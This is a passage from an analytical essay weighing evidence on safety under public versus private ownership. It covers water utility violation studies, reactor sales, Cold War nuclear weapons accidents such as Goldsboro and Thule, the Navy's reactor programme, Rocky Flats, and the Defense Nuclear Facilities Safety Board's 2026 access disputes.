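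The average water utility committed 0.15 health violations and 0.69 monitoring violations a year. Public ownership added 0.02 and 0.18 respectively, which the paper reports as increases of 14% and 29%. The model implies a larger relative gap, because those percentages divide the increase for a typical utility by the average for all utilities, which the worst performers pull up. The model's coefficient for health violations is 0.48, which multiplies the expected count by e^0.48, or about 1.6. A public utility would therefore commit roughly 60% more health violations than an otherwise identical private one, but violations are so rare that this amounts to one extra every fifty years.

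All four of these results were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. But the air result is less secure than the water result. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of large polluter to the air comparison, public plants still did worse, but the gap was no longer significant. They attribute this to the variety of the plants, since a town's incinerator has little in common with a company's aluminium smelter. That is plausible, and they had a good reason to focus on power plants and hospitals, the industries with the most public facilities. Still, the air finding covers only those two industries and may not hold in others.

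The evidence on punishment is thinner, and only the result on fines gives the second prediction solid support. Regulators were about equally likely to sanction public and private power plants and hospitals that broke the rules, but they fined the public ones about 20% less often. That gap was statistically significant, though much narrower than the 70% against 40% in the invented example of the filter. Regulators also took formal action against public water utilities three percentage points less often than against private ones. The p-value was 0.18, so a gap at least this large would turn up about 18% of the time if ownership made no difference. Konisky and Teodoro argue that this result should count anyway because they had records for nearly every utility rather than a sample. Their argument is unconvincing because they also say that significance in their study measures whether a pattern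 stands out from random variation, and this one does not.

All these figures also depend on which violations regulators detected and reported. GAO reported in 2011 that states were failing to report many drinking-water violations to EPA. Konisky and Teodoro assume that these gaps affect public and private utilities equally, and they think any bias would be more likely to hide violations by public utilities than by private ones.

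### Why studies of water utilities disagree

Wallsten and Kosec (2008), in *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition*, examined every community water system in the country from 1997 to 2003 and concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance. Konisky and Teodoro reply in a footnote that the earlier study did find several differences, and that its results broadly match their own after allowing for differences in method.

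The reply is half right. Wallsten and Kosec did find differences, but their direction depends on the size of the system. Among large systems, private owners committed fewer monitoring violations, as Konisky and Teodoro would expect, but more contaminant violations, the opposite of what Konisky and Teodoro found.

Later work has not settled the matter. Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, used three decades of records on 317,587 systems, including campsites and petrol stations with their own wells. *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?* covers the same years as Konisky and Teodoro but includes smaller systems, and its results favour public owners.

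| Study | Systems | Health or contaminant violations | Monitoring violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konisky and Teodoro | 4,277 serving at least 10,000 people, 2010–2013 | More under public owners | More under public owners |
| Wallsten and Kosec | All community systems, 1997–2003 | Small systems: more under public owners. Large: more under private | Small systems: more under private owners. Large: more under public |
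| Fu and colleagues | 317,587 of all sizes, 1988–2017 | More under public owners | More under private owners, except above 50,000 people |
| *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?* | 52,011, 2010–2013 | More under private owners, depending on size | More under private owners, depending on size |

Much of the disagreement comes from what "private" means in each sample. Most private systems are tiny. Wallsten and Kosec checked the names of the smallest and found mostly mobile-home parks, blocks of flats, resorts and hotels. Their owners are poor proxies for companies with engineering departments, and samples that include thousands of them make private ownership look worse at monitoring and reporting. In the data that Fu and colleagues used, public systems committed about 0.09 fewer monitoring violations a year than private ones, but among systems serving more than 50,000 people, the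 public ones committed about 0.14 more. Large utilities are the better comparison for national agencies, which are large professional organisations. All three studies that examine large utilities separately find more missed tests and reports under public owners, although Fu and colleagues' inventory contains only 184 private systems serving more than 50,000 people.

A utility can also keep its count of contaminant violations low by not testing. Fu and colleagues point out that fixing a contaminant violation may require new pipes or a new treatment process, whereas a missed test costs very little. States issued formal orders for about 9% of contaminant violations and 4% of monitoring violations. The researchers also found many private systems in EPA's files that had missed a required sample and never sent it in. They suspect that some owners do this deliberately. Violation records alone therefore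 cannot show whether a low count of contaminant violations reflects clean water or a lack of testing.

### What happens when an owner sells

A comparison of public and private systems is also a comparison of different places, and no list of controls covers everything that differs between them. Sales offer a way round this, because the same plant can be observed under both kinds of owner. Economists usually analyse them with a method called difference-in-differences:

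effect of sale = (change at sold plants) − (change at similar unsold plants).

If violations fell by three a year at the sold plants and by one at the others over the same period, the method attributes a fall of two to the sale. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales.

*Privatization and Quality* (Sorensen Montoya, 2024) is the most direct test of public ownership. It traces 49 town water systems in four states that private companies bought between 2001 and 2022, and compares them with similar systems that stayed public. After a sale, a system had about 1.4 fewer violations a year than it otherwise would have, and 1.1 of that drop came from better monitoring and reporting. The drop in health violations was small and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. But the results of the water tests showed that average contaminant levels relative to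 legal limits fell by 20%, and levels of contaminants that pose an immediate danger fell by 30%. The water itself seems to have improved, which answers much of the worry about missing tests.

However, the sales changed more than the type of owner. The buyers were often large companies with specialists whom a small town could not afford, and they merged 11 of the 49 systems into bigger neighbours (leaving those out did not change the main results). The fall of 1.4 violations a year is larger than the average for all the systems in the study, about 1.2, so the systems that towns sold would presumably have done worse than most without a sale. The study shows that struggling small waterworks improve when a large regulated company takes them over, but a large, well-funded agency might gain nothing from the same change.

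Money is probably a big part of the explanation. In Pennsylvania in 2020, 4,000 gallons of water a month cost a household about $63 from a private company and $36 from a town. This fits the compliance model's assumption that firms can pass on costs more easily. If money is part of the reason, cheaper finance should also help without a change of owner. *Water Works* (Keiser, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) found that federal loans to water systems reduced pollution and lowered death rates among older Americans. When his own study appeared, Konisky also warned that privatisation was not the only solution and could reduce accountability.

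### Nuclear reactors and the profit motive

Nuclear reactors are more comparable to dangerous technology than water utilities are. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) studied what happened when utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent producers, mostly around 2001. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, while the buyers sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would compromise safety to save money.

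Hausman compared sold and unsold reactors and found that safety improved after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that point to a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation. Hausman concedes that the estimates are noisy, because such events are rare. Other researchers had found that the sold reactors also generated considerably more electricity, so the safety improvements did not come from running the reactors less.

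Her explanation is that a reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so an owner who sells at market prices loses a lot of profit every day it stands idle. The owner therefore invests in maintenance to prevent faults that would force a shutdown. She stresses that this depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. The same mechanism appears in the example of the inspector who can halt work at an agency, except that here the halt costs money instead of delaying a mission. The mechanism may fail near the end of a reactor's life, when an owner with no future profits to protect has less reason to pay for repairs.

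The improvement itself is now in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the research on initiating events and corrected several problems with its data and methods. The effect of the sales became much smaller and less significant. When they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only the years before 2008, the effect was no longer significant in any version of the analysis. A real change in how companies ran their reactors should not depend on two years out of a decade or so. The corrections do not cover Hausman's other measures, such as fires and radiation doses.

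Even the original result would have shown little about state ownership, because investors owned most of the sellers. Hausman calls them "public utilities" in the abstract, which in American usage means companies that serve the public. There were exceptions, such as the New York Power Authority, a state body that sold two reactors in 2000, but the study mostly compares private owners with a strong profit motive to private owners with a weak one.

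That comparison still bears on one argument for agencies, which is that they have no profits to gain by cutting corners. If the profit motive were as dangerous as this argument implies, the reactors should have become less safe after they were sold. Neither study found that they did, although a statistically insignificant result cannot rule out a small decline in safety. The absence of a profit motive therefore seems to be a modest advantage at best when a regulator can shut plants down.

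### Hospitals, workplaces and data breaches

The evidence outside utilities is patchier. Several studies have examined whether more patients die when governments contract out public health care to companies, and Sorensen Montoya describes their results as mixed. In workplace safety, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration can fine private employers but not other federal agencies, except the Postal Service. A difference in injury rates could therefore come from weaker enforcement as much as from how agencies manage their staff. Data breaches are even harder to compare, because companies and agencies face different disclosure rules and an intelligence agency can classify the fact that a breach occurred.

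### From waterworks to secret agencies

Every measure in these studies counts something fairly common, such as a late report or an unplanned shutdown, because serious accidents are too rare to compare. If a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that damages its core, fifty reactors running for ten years would have an average of 0.05 such accidents among them. If selling the reactors had doubled the risk, the average would be 0.1. In both cases the most likely number of accidents is zero, so researchers could not detect even a doubling of the risk from the accident record.

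Hausman assumes that minor faults and disasters are correlated. This is reasonable for the faults she counts, because an initiating event is the first step in many accident sequences, but it does not hold for every routine measure of safety. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as evidence that its plants were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, and managers had reduced injuries while neglecting the risk of an explosion. Similarly, an agency that files every form on time may still store plutonium unsafely.

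The local bodies that dominate the public side of these samples also differ from intelligence agencies in how they fund safeguards. A town waterworks has to ask voters to accept higher bills. A defence or intelligence agency with a large budget and support in Congress may find it much easier to pay for a safeguard, which would narrow the gap with private firms. The closest equivalents in the water data are federally owned systems, most of which serve military bases and national parks. In Wallsten and Kosec's raw averages, these had the fewest contaminant violations of any ownership type, at 0.05 a year against about 0.10 for both towns and private owners. But they also had 1.3 monitoring violations a year, nearly twice as many as the towns, so some of the difference in contaminant violations may again be due to missed tests. Konisky and Teodoro, who controlled for other differences, found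 that federal facilities had more violations than private ones, as public facilities generally did, but their sample included very few federal facilities.

In theory, secrecy should widen the gap, though none of these studies observed a secret agency. A waterworks has a regulator that sees its test results and customers who receive a report on them every year. Wallsten and Kosec found fewer violations in counties with many separate water systems, and they suggest that customers and regulators there can compare a bad system with its neighbours. There is no similar agency to compare the NSA with, and the public does not see its results.

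## Nuclear weapons and reactors: what archives and accident inquiries show

Researchers have no private nuclear arsenal to compare with the American one, so they have to rely on its old records. The armed services and the weapons laboratories wrote long secret reports on their accidents, and historians have obtained some of them, usually decades later.

Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), used such records to ask whether Perrow's theory of normal accidents or high-reliability theory better fits the history of US nuclear forces. The arsenal was a hard test for Perrow's theory because it had nearly everything high-reliability theorists recommend. Its leaders dreaded an accident, money was plentiful, crews trained constantly, and most systems had backups.

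### Two close calls

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired it wrongly, and it sounded the klaxon for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear missiles. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they assumed that war had begun. They were already moving when an officer learned of the mistake, drove onto the runway and flashed his headlights to stop them.

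Each arrangement made sense by itself. Linked alarms warn every base if saboteurs attack several at once, and the Air Force had spread its fighters over small airfields so that one strike could not destroy them all. But with these precautions in place, one bad wire caused an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters on a night when armed American bombers were also in the air. A man in a car stopped the fighters after the planned safeguards had not.

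Sagan's chapter on Thule concerns a backup for the American radar station there, in northern Greenland, which scanned for Soviet missiles. If commanders lost contact with the station, they could not tell whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, therefore kept a B-52 over the station at all times so that the crew could report what had happened, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). The bomber was also on airborne alert, ready to attack the Soviet Union, so it carried four hydrogen bombs.

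On 21 January 1968, seat cushions near a heating vent on the plane caught fire. Six of the seven crew ejected or bailed out safely and one died. The plane hit the sea ice about seven miles from the base, where the conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

Sagan considered what would have happened if the plane had crashed into the radar station. Commanders would have lost contact with the station and, at the same moment, with the bomber whose crew was supposed to tell them why the station had gone silent. If a bomb had also produced a nuclear explosion, the evidence would have looked much like the start of a Soviet attack. The Air Force had added the bomber to prevent a false alarm, but the bomber could also have caused a very convincing one. Perrow's theory predicts this kind of trouble from backups.

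Sagan's other cases include lost bombers that flew into the Soviet warning net and Air Force officers who tampered with missiles so they could launch them without orders. He concluded that the history fits Perrow's theory better. He also thought the services had learned less from their close calls than the high-reliability school would expect, partly because people who report an error risk being blamed for it. Todd La Porte of that school replied that he and his colleagues had described how certain organisations worked and never promised that their methods would always be enough.

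A close call is hard to interpret because one can count it as a failure of the system or as proof that the system recovers. It helps to ask what stopped the accident from getting worse. A close call lends some support to high-reliability theory if a safeguard worked as designed, but none if the outcome depended on where a burning aircraft happened to fall. By that test, Thule counts against the arsenal's managers, while Volk Field is mixed because a well-trained officer improvised successfully. Sagan searched the files for trouble, so his findings, like those of an accident inquiry, cannot show how often such events happened.

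### Goldsboro

The accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, is the best-documented close call with a weapon itself. Early American bombs had a removable core of nuclear material. Crews stored the core separately, and without it a bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the military adopted sealed-pit weapons, which had the nuclear material built in and were always ready for use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 1958 that "four separate control mechanisms" made accidental detonation a "negligible factor". A briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero".

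On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro and dropped two sealed-pit Mark 39 bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons. In normal use, the crew would arm the bomb with a cockpit switch, and releasing it would pull out safety pins and start a generator. A timer would then run, a parachute would open and a battery would supply high voltage for detonation. As the aircraft came apart, it pulled the lanyards on one bomb's safety pins. That bomb went through almost the whole sequence on its way down and landed nearly intact under its parachute. It did not explode because its arming switch was still on "safe".

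The second bomb was further from detonation because its parachute failed to open and its high-voltage battery never started. Its switch was more worrying because hitting the ground turned the indicator to "armed", though the impact also broke the electrical contacts that the bomb would have needed to detonate.

Eight years later Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs most of a warhead's non-nuclear parts, reviewed the accident in a memo. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* quotes his conclusion that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. He judged the bomb inadequately safe for flights on airborne alert. The switch worked when other safeguards failed, as a safeguard should, but it was not dependable, since the National Security Archive reports that the same type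 had failed in other incidents. The accident also shows that the four mechanisms the Joint Chiefs had counted were less separate than they seemed, because the break-up of one aircraft could defeat several of them.

Even specialists can misread such files. When the National Security Archive, a private research group, first posted Sandia's 1961 report, its editor thought the second bomb had come closest to exploding. Eric Schlosser, a journalist who had written a book on weapons accidents, pointed out the mistake, and the group corrected it within two days. Readers without access to the files could not have caught the error.

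Airborne alert continued after Goldsboro. In 1966, another B-52 collided with a tanker over Palomares, Spain, killing seven men and contaminating farmland with plutonium. The Pentagon stopped the flights only after Thule, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

### The safety standards for warheads

The accidents of the 1960s led officials to adopt a target of no more than a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an accidental nuclear detonation in an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order of 5 August 2026, gives the current limits for new and refurbished warheads. The probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident, such as a fire or crash.

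A third limit concerns the conventional explosive around the core, which must go off at several points almost at once to compress the core properly. A weapon is one-point safe if an explosion that starts at a single point, as it might in a crash, produces almost no nuclear yield. For such an explosion, the order allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of 4 pounds (1.8 kg) of TNT. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013), some early American designs were not one-point safe.

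The order also covers workers who assemble or dismantle warheads. At least two independent barriers must block every credible chain of events that could lead to an unintended detonation, so that one still works if the other fails. A senior official can approve work with only one barrier if other measures make it safe enough. The department concedes in the order that prevention "implies an absolute assurance that cannot be guaranteed", which is more candid than the Joint Chiefs were in 1958.

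Engineers cannot crash enough bombers to verify that the chance of a nuclear detonation in a crash is one in a million, so they test components, estimate how often each will fail, and combine the estimates. The combined estimate will be far too low if a single crash can defeat several barriers at once, just as the failure of a shared power supply can disable two alarms. Newer designs try to address this with parts that fail in a safe state. A fire, for example, should disable the firing circuit before it can weaken the barrier that isolates the circuit from stray electricity.

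### Why engineers and the services disagreed

A nuclear weapon must work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. Each added safety device helps with the second requirement but may interfere with the first, because the device itself can fail. Officers who planned for war saw this drawback immediately, while the benefit was protection from an accident that had never happened. In 1959 General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, called for a "point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and speed on the other. Sandia's engineers accepted the trade-off, and in their own survey that year they described safety as "a matter of playing percentages".

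They disagreed over how safe the existing weapons were and who had the authority to decide. William Stevens, a safety engineer at Sandia for some thirty years, wrote a history of these disputes, which the National Security Archive (2022) published in part after a request that took eight years. Sandia had invented a sensor that kept a missile's warhead from arming until it detected the forces of a real launch. Sandia's staff called the sensors "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

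In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, signed a letter warning that seven types of air-delivered weapon should be given safer parts or retired. His staff took a board of burned and crushed weapon components to briefings in Washington. Stevens recalled that some defence officials took the briefings as a challenge to their management of the stockpile and reacted so angrily that "their comments defied reason". He described the government's response as mostly delay.

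A formal review in the mid-1970s could not determine how unsafe some weapons would be in a fire or crash. Taken literally, this finding might have meant replacing the whole stockpile. Senior officials decided instead that, since no weapon had detonated by accident, they could commission more studies and improve safety gradually. NASA's managers reasoned in much the same way about the O-rings. Gradual improvement was defensible, because replacing thousands of warheads would have been slow and expensive, and moving and opening them carries risks too. But the lack of a catastrophe did not justify waiting, since the review had just shown that nobody knew how likely one was.

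The Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, but the W69 warhead, one of the worst cases, remained in service for another eleven years. B-52s on ground alert carried it on a short-range missile. The problem became public when Senator John Glenn took an interest, the heads of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress, and The Washington Post reported on it. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney permanently banned loading these missiles on alert bombers in peacetime.

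The quarrel sometimes ended sooner, as it did over the Navy's Polaris A-3 missile. A review found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the missile's shielding and launch it without permission. The Navy proposed a repair, but Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission thought it inadequate, and a senior Pentagon official agreed. The Navy had to spend millions of dollars on a better one, and Shay got a pay rise. This is good evidence for giving a second agency a say over the operator's equipment. But Stevens tells all these stories from Sandia's side, and the services' own files might make their objections look more reasonable.

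### What the absence of a detonation proves

No American nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident. This is an achievement, given the number of weapons that crews have transported, repaired and sometimes dropped. In December 1964, for example, the part of a Minuteman missile that held the warhead fell about 75 feet (23 metres) to the floor of its silo without a detonation.

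The record is still far too short to show that warheads meet the standard of a one-in-a-million risk of nuclear detonation per accident. The Defense Department's official list has 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. Even if every one had given a complete weapon a chance to detonate, that record would show only that the risk was below about 9% per accident, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is about 90,000 times higher than the standard. The actual evidence is weaker, because some of the early accidents involved bombs without their cores.

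So the record rules out gross carelessness, and confidence in the much lower figures must rest on testing and design. That confidence is better justified for modern warheads than it was for the Mark 39, and bombers no longer circle with them in peacetime. But handling errors have continued, and standards for a warhead's electronics do not prevent a crew from loading the wrong missile. In 2007 the Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and they sat unguarded for hours.

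### The Navy's reactors

The best case for government safety practice is the programme that builds and runs the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it from 1949 to 1982. Its reactors have run for a combined total of more than 7,000 years, and the Navy reports no reactor accident in that time. Soviet submarines, with broadly similar technology, had several. A coolant leak on the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight men within weeks, and an explosion during refuelling near Vladivostok in 1985 killed ten. The large difference between the two navies favours the high-reliability theory, because Perrow expected accidents to depend mainly on the technology.

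Rickover's office, now called Naval Reactors, controls design, training, operation and disposal, so designers and operators cannot blame each other's departments. Its representatives at shipyards and laboratories report to headquarters instead of to the local manager. Rickover personally interviewed the officers who wanted to join, and insisted that each job have one identifiable person responsible for it. Ships had to report minor faults as well as serious ones, so his engineers had many small failures to learn from. A 1982 executive order, which Congress later made law, gave his successors eight-year terms. That is roughly four times as long as many senior officials stay, and long enough for a director to face the results of skipped maintenance.

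Navies also have a strong incentive to run their reactors safely. Naval reactors sit in harbours close to cities, and many of those harbours belong to allies who could refuse entry after one bad accident. In the compliance model, the "other losses" from a failure would be enormous. The crew also sleep within a few dozen metres of the reactor. An intelligence agency faces less immediate consequences when its database leaks other people's secrets.

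Naval Reactors regulates itself. It sends new designs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for review but needs no licence. The 2026 order on warhead safety also lets the office's director apply the requirements to naval work "as deemed appropriate". So a separate regulator is not always necessary, but the office has had outside checks. Congress's auditors, for example, examined its shore facilities in 1991 and found no significant deficiencies.

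The Navy's more than 7,000 reactor-years without an accident imply a yearly risk below about 0.04% per reactor, which is much more informative than anything in the weapons record. But American commercial power stations have had only one core meltdown, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If naval reactors had the same underlying risk, they would still have had about a one-in-four chance of avoiding a meltdown so far, so this count alone doesn't justify much confidence that the Navy is safer than the power companies. Most of the Navy's detailed operating reports are also secret.

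A submarine can also be unsafe even when its reactor is safe. The submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a leak had probably caused an electrical fault that shut the reactor down, leaving the submarine without enough power to reach the surface. By the programme's definition, this was not a reactor accident. The Navy later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster, and introduced strict certification for the parts that keep water out.

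In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped daily checks of the reactor's coolant for weeks and falsified the log. It removed the captain. The case shows that the Navy's safety culture can fail on a single submarine, but also that the Navy was still checking logs after half a century without a reactor disaster.

Naval Reactors also has unusual resources and a narrow job. The Department of Energy (2025) requested $2.35 billion for the programme for 2026, 21% more than the year before, and the Navy pays many other costs. The office has spent decades refining one family of reactors. An agency with a new technology, a changing mission and a director who leaves after two years could copy the reporting rules and still get much worse results.

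### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Most of the government's nuclear programme had no one like Rickover. Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission made weapons, promoted nuclear power and licensed the companies that produced it. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, describes a comfortable alliance of electricity companies, the commission and a friendly congressional committee. The alliance weakened in 1971, when a court ruled that the commission had to assess a reactor's environmental effects itself instead of relying on the company's account. The following year the commission opened hearings on emergency cooling systems. Critics at the hearings accused it of hiding technical doubts and intimidating staff who raised them, and the publicity damaged it badly. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulation of civilian reactors in 1975, and Congress abolished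 the committee two years later.

Benson tested whether tougher licensing made reactors safer. He counted the reports that operators must file when, for example, a safety system fails or a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. His data covered 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020. Controlling for age, size, the builder's experience and other factors, he found that a 1% longer review for an operating licence went with about 0.4% fewer reports. In the model's terms,

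expected reports ∝ (review time)^−0.4.

Reviews averaged 21 months for reactors licensed before the 1971 ruling and 82 months, or 3.9 times as long, for those that applied after it. In the model, that increase is associated with 42% fewer reports (3.9^−0.4 ≈ 0.58).

This evidence is suggestive, but it is only indirectly about the split. All the reports date from after 1984, when every reactor had the same separate regulator, and Benson compares reactors of similar age. He therefore measures how safety varies with the length of a review, and can't show what would have happened if the old commission had survived. He acknowledges that his method does not establish cause. Some reviews took longer because a company had suspended construction, which has little to do with scrutiny. The incidents are mostly minor, and the operators report them themselves.

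Only some kinds of scrutiny were associated with better results. Neither the time spent on construction permits nor the number of documents that state governments filed in the proceedings made a measurable difference. Benson suspects that operating reviews mattered because they dealt with a particular plant's procedures and limits, whereas states often objected to a reactor's location. If he is right, an agency's reviewers need detailed knowledge of how a facility will run, and making licensing take longer would not help by itself.

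He also found that reactors that traditional utilities had sold to independent producers filed about 17% fewer reports, which fits Hausman's original finding better than the later correction. But investor-owned reactors filed about 20% more reports than publicly owned ones, although chance could explain that gap.

### Weapons plants: Mayak and Rocky Flats

The 1974 law left the weapons plants under the agency that needed their output. Mayak, the Soviet plutonium complex in the Urals, shows how badly such an arrangement can go when there is no outside check. In 1957 the cooling system of a waste tank there failed, and the instruments did not alert the operators. The waste dried out and exploded on 29 September with a force usually estimated at 70 tonnes of TNT or more. About 2 million curies of radioactivity drifted off the site. The authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people, some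 only after a year or longer, and generally did not tell them why.

The CIA had reports of the accident within a few years and also kept quiet. Engineers at Hanford, the Washington state site that made plutonium for American bombs, were storing similar waste in tanks and could have used the information. When the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described the accident in a British magazine in 1976, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story rubbish.

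In December 1949, the American plant at Hanford deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine in a military experiment on how to detect Soviet plants. The people downwind learned of it in 1986, after 37 years, while the Soviet government admitted the Mayak explosion after 32. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because the Soviet accident was far larger and Hanford's release was intentional. Still, they show that even in a democracy, secrecy rules can keep people from learning about a nearby danger for decades. Americans got the documents because citizens and reporters had a legal right to request them, whereas Soviet citizens had to wait for their leaders to change policy.

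Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of American warheads. The Energy Department owned the plant, and the company Rockwell International ran it. On 6 June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency came to the plant for what its managers thought was a briefing on a terrorist threat, then presented a search warrant. The agents suspected illegal storage, dumping and burning of hazardous waste. Production of the cores stopped that year and never resumed there.

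Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million. The Justice Department's refusal to let one agency sue another had not protected the contractor from criminal charges. Prosecutors charged no individuals, although members of the grand jury wanted to indict some, including Energy Department officials, and they never proved some of the most alarming suspicions, such as secret burning at night. Even so, Rockwell had broken the law for years at a plant that the Energy Department supervised every day, and it took armed investigators from outside the department, with a judge's warrant, to establish that.

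### The safety board in 2025 and 2026

In 1988, after the Chernobyl disaster and a series of revelations about the American weapons plants, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the Department of Energy's defense nuclear facilities. The board can make recommendations but cannot order the department to follow them. According to GAO, it had about 110 staff in 2025 to oversee roughly 100 facilities, with resident inspectors at five of the ten sites. The inspectors' weekly reports are public, which is rare for weapons work.

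The board's advice is often specific. In January 2024 it found that Los Alamos had not analysed some possible accidents in moving radioactive material around the site, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. It also questioned the design of a new plutonium plant in South Carolina, whose planners assumed that workers would see or smell a spill or fire and get out before they received any radiation dose. A manager in a hurry can easily overlook such points. But outside reviewers in 2018 found the board's members so divided that staff morale and the board's effectiveness suffered.

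The Energy Department also tried in 2018 to restrict what the board could see, until Congress strengthened the board's right of access. The two bodies signed an agreement in 2022 that seemed to work for a while. In a letter to Congress, Summers (2025), then the acting chairman, reported no denials of access in the first half of 2025. He left in October, and the term of the one remaining member, Patricia Lee, runs until October 2027 (Nuclear News, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, 2025).

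In a very different letter the next summer, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress on 10 July that the department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months, and called its problems with access "the most significant in its history". The department had removed the board's staff from a regular call between sites about safety problems, and had blacked out parts of reports from the Nevada test site. It had also refused to release the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads.

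The board also had to abandon a review of electrical testers at Pantex. Workers connect these testers to nuclear explosives, and a stray current could be dangerous. The department paused its cooperation in March, saying it needed to decide whether the board had jurisdiction over the subject, and had given no answer by July. Lee wrote to the energy secretary in April asking for a plan to resolve the disputes by the end of May, but the secretary did not reply.

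The department gave reasons for most refusals, saying that some documents were drafts or internal advice and that others covered buildings outside the board's remit. A safety adviser is most useful before a decision, when a change takes a few hours of redesign instead of a rebuilt wall, though an agency does need some room to discuss ideas before it settles on one. The board had seen much of this material for years, in one case for a decade, without any obvious harm. According to the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, the board's staff consider the new denials worse than those of 2018.

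The board was too weak to resist because by January 2026 it had gone a year without a quorum and, as The Spokesman-Review had warned, lost the power at that point to issue formal recommendations. *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that by November the White House had still not nominated enough members. The dispute over access to Nevada's nuclear site was also continuing that month (Neugeboren, 2026). Leaving seats empty and letters unanswered was enough to undermine the board's oversight, even though the board still existed and kept its legal right to "prompt and unfettered access".

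Meanwhile the department is rewriting its own rules and trying to produce more weapons. It asked for 29% more money for weapons work in 2026. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under "Project Velocity" to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026) reports that the department is reviewing about 80 internal orders to speed up that work. The board has asked for drafts of new radiation rules and for a memorandum on removing the principle that sites should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit. By July the board had received neither. Opponents of the principle argue that it makes sites spend heavily to avoid doses whose harm is unproven. That may be true at the lowest doses, but outsiders cannot judge the department's case while it withholds the memorandum. Some of the old orders may be useless paperwork, and removing only those would do no harm.

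The changes reach civilian reactors too. In May 2025 President Trump told the Energy Department to authorise privately built test reactors outside its laboratories, with a target of three in operation by 4 July 2026. The department therefore both promotes these reactors and approves their safety, as the Atomic Energy Commission once did. A new rule described in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* lets companies use such approvals as evidence when they apply for commercial licences for the same designs. The commission still makes the final decision, and a reactor that has run provides better evidence than a design on paper. But its reviewers may accept the department's analysis instead of checking it. If Benson's relationship were causal and held for new designs, halving the time spent on an operating review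 would mean about 32% more reported incidents.

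## Government biological laboratories: outbreak investigations and inspections

Government departments own many of the laboratories that handle the most dangerous microbes. In the United States, two of those departments also inspect such laboratories, much as the Energy Department oversees safety at its own weapons plants. But an escaped microbe can infect people beyond the laboratory, and outsiders can sometimes work out where it came from.

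### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million near the Urals. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that people usually catch from livestock, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected that Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city, had released the bacteria into the air, perhaps through work banned by the 1972 treaty against biological weapons.

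The meat story had some factual basis. The region's livestock had carried anthrax since before the 1917 revolution, and animals south of the city died of it that spring. In 1988, Soviet doctors presented the official version in the United States, reporting 96 cases and 64 deaths. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and three colleagues found it plausible but wanted more evidence.

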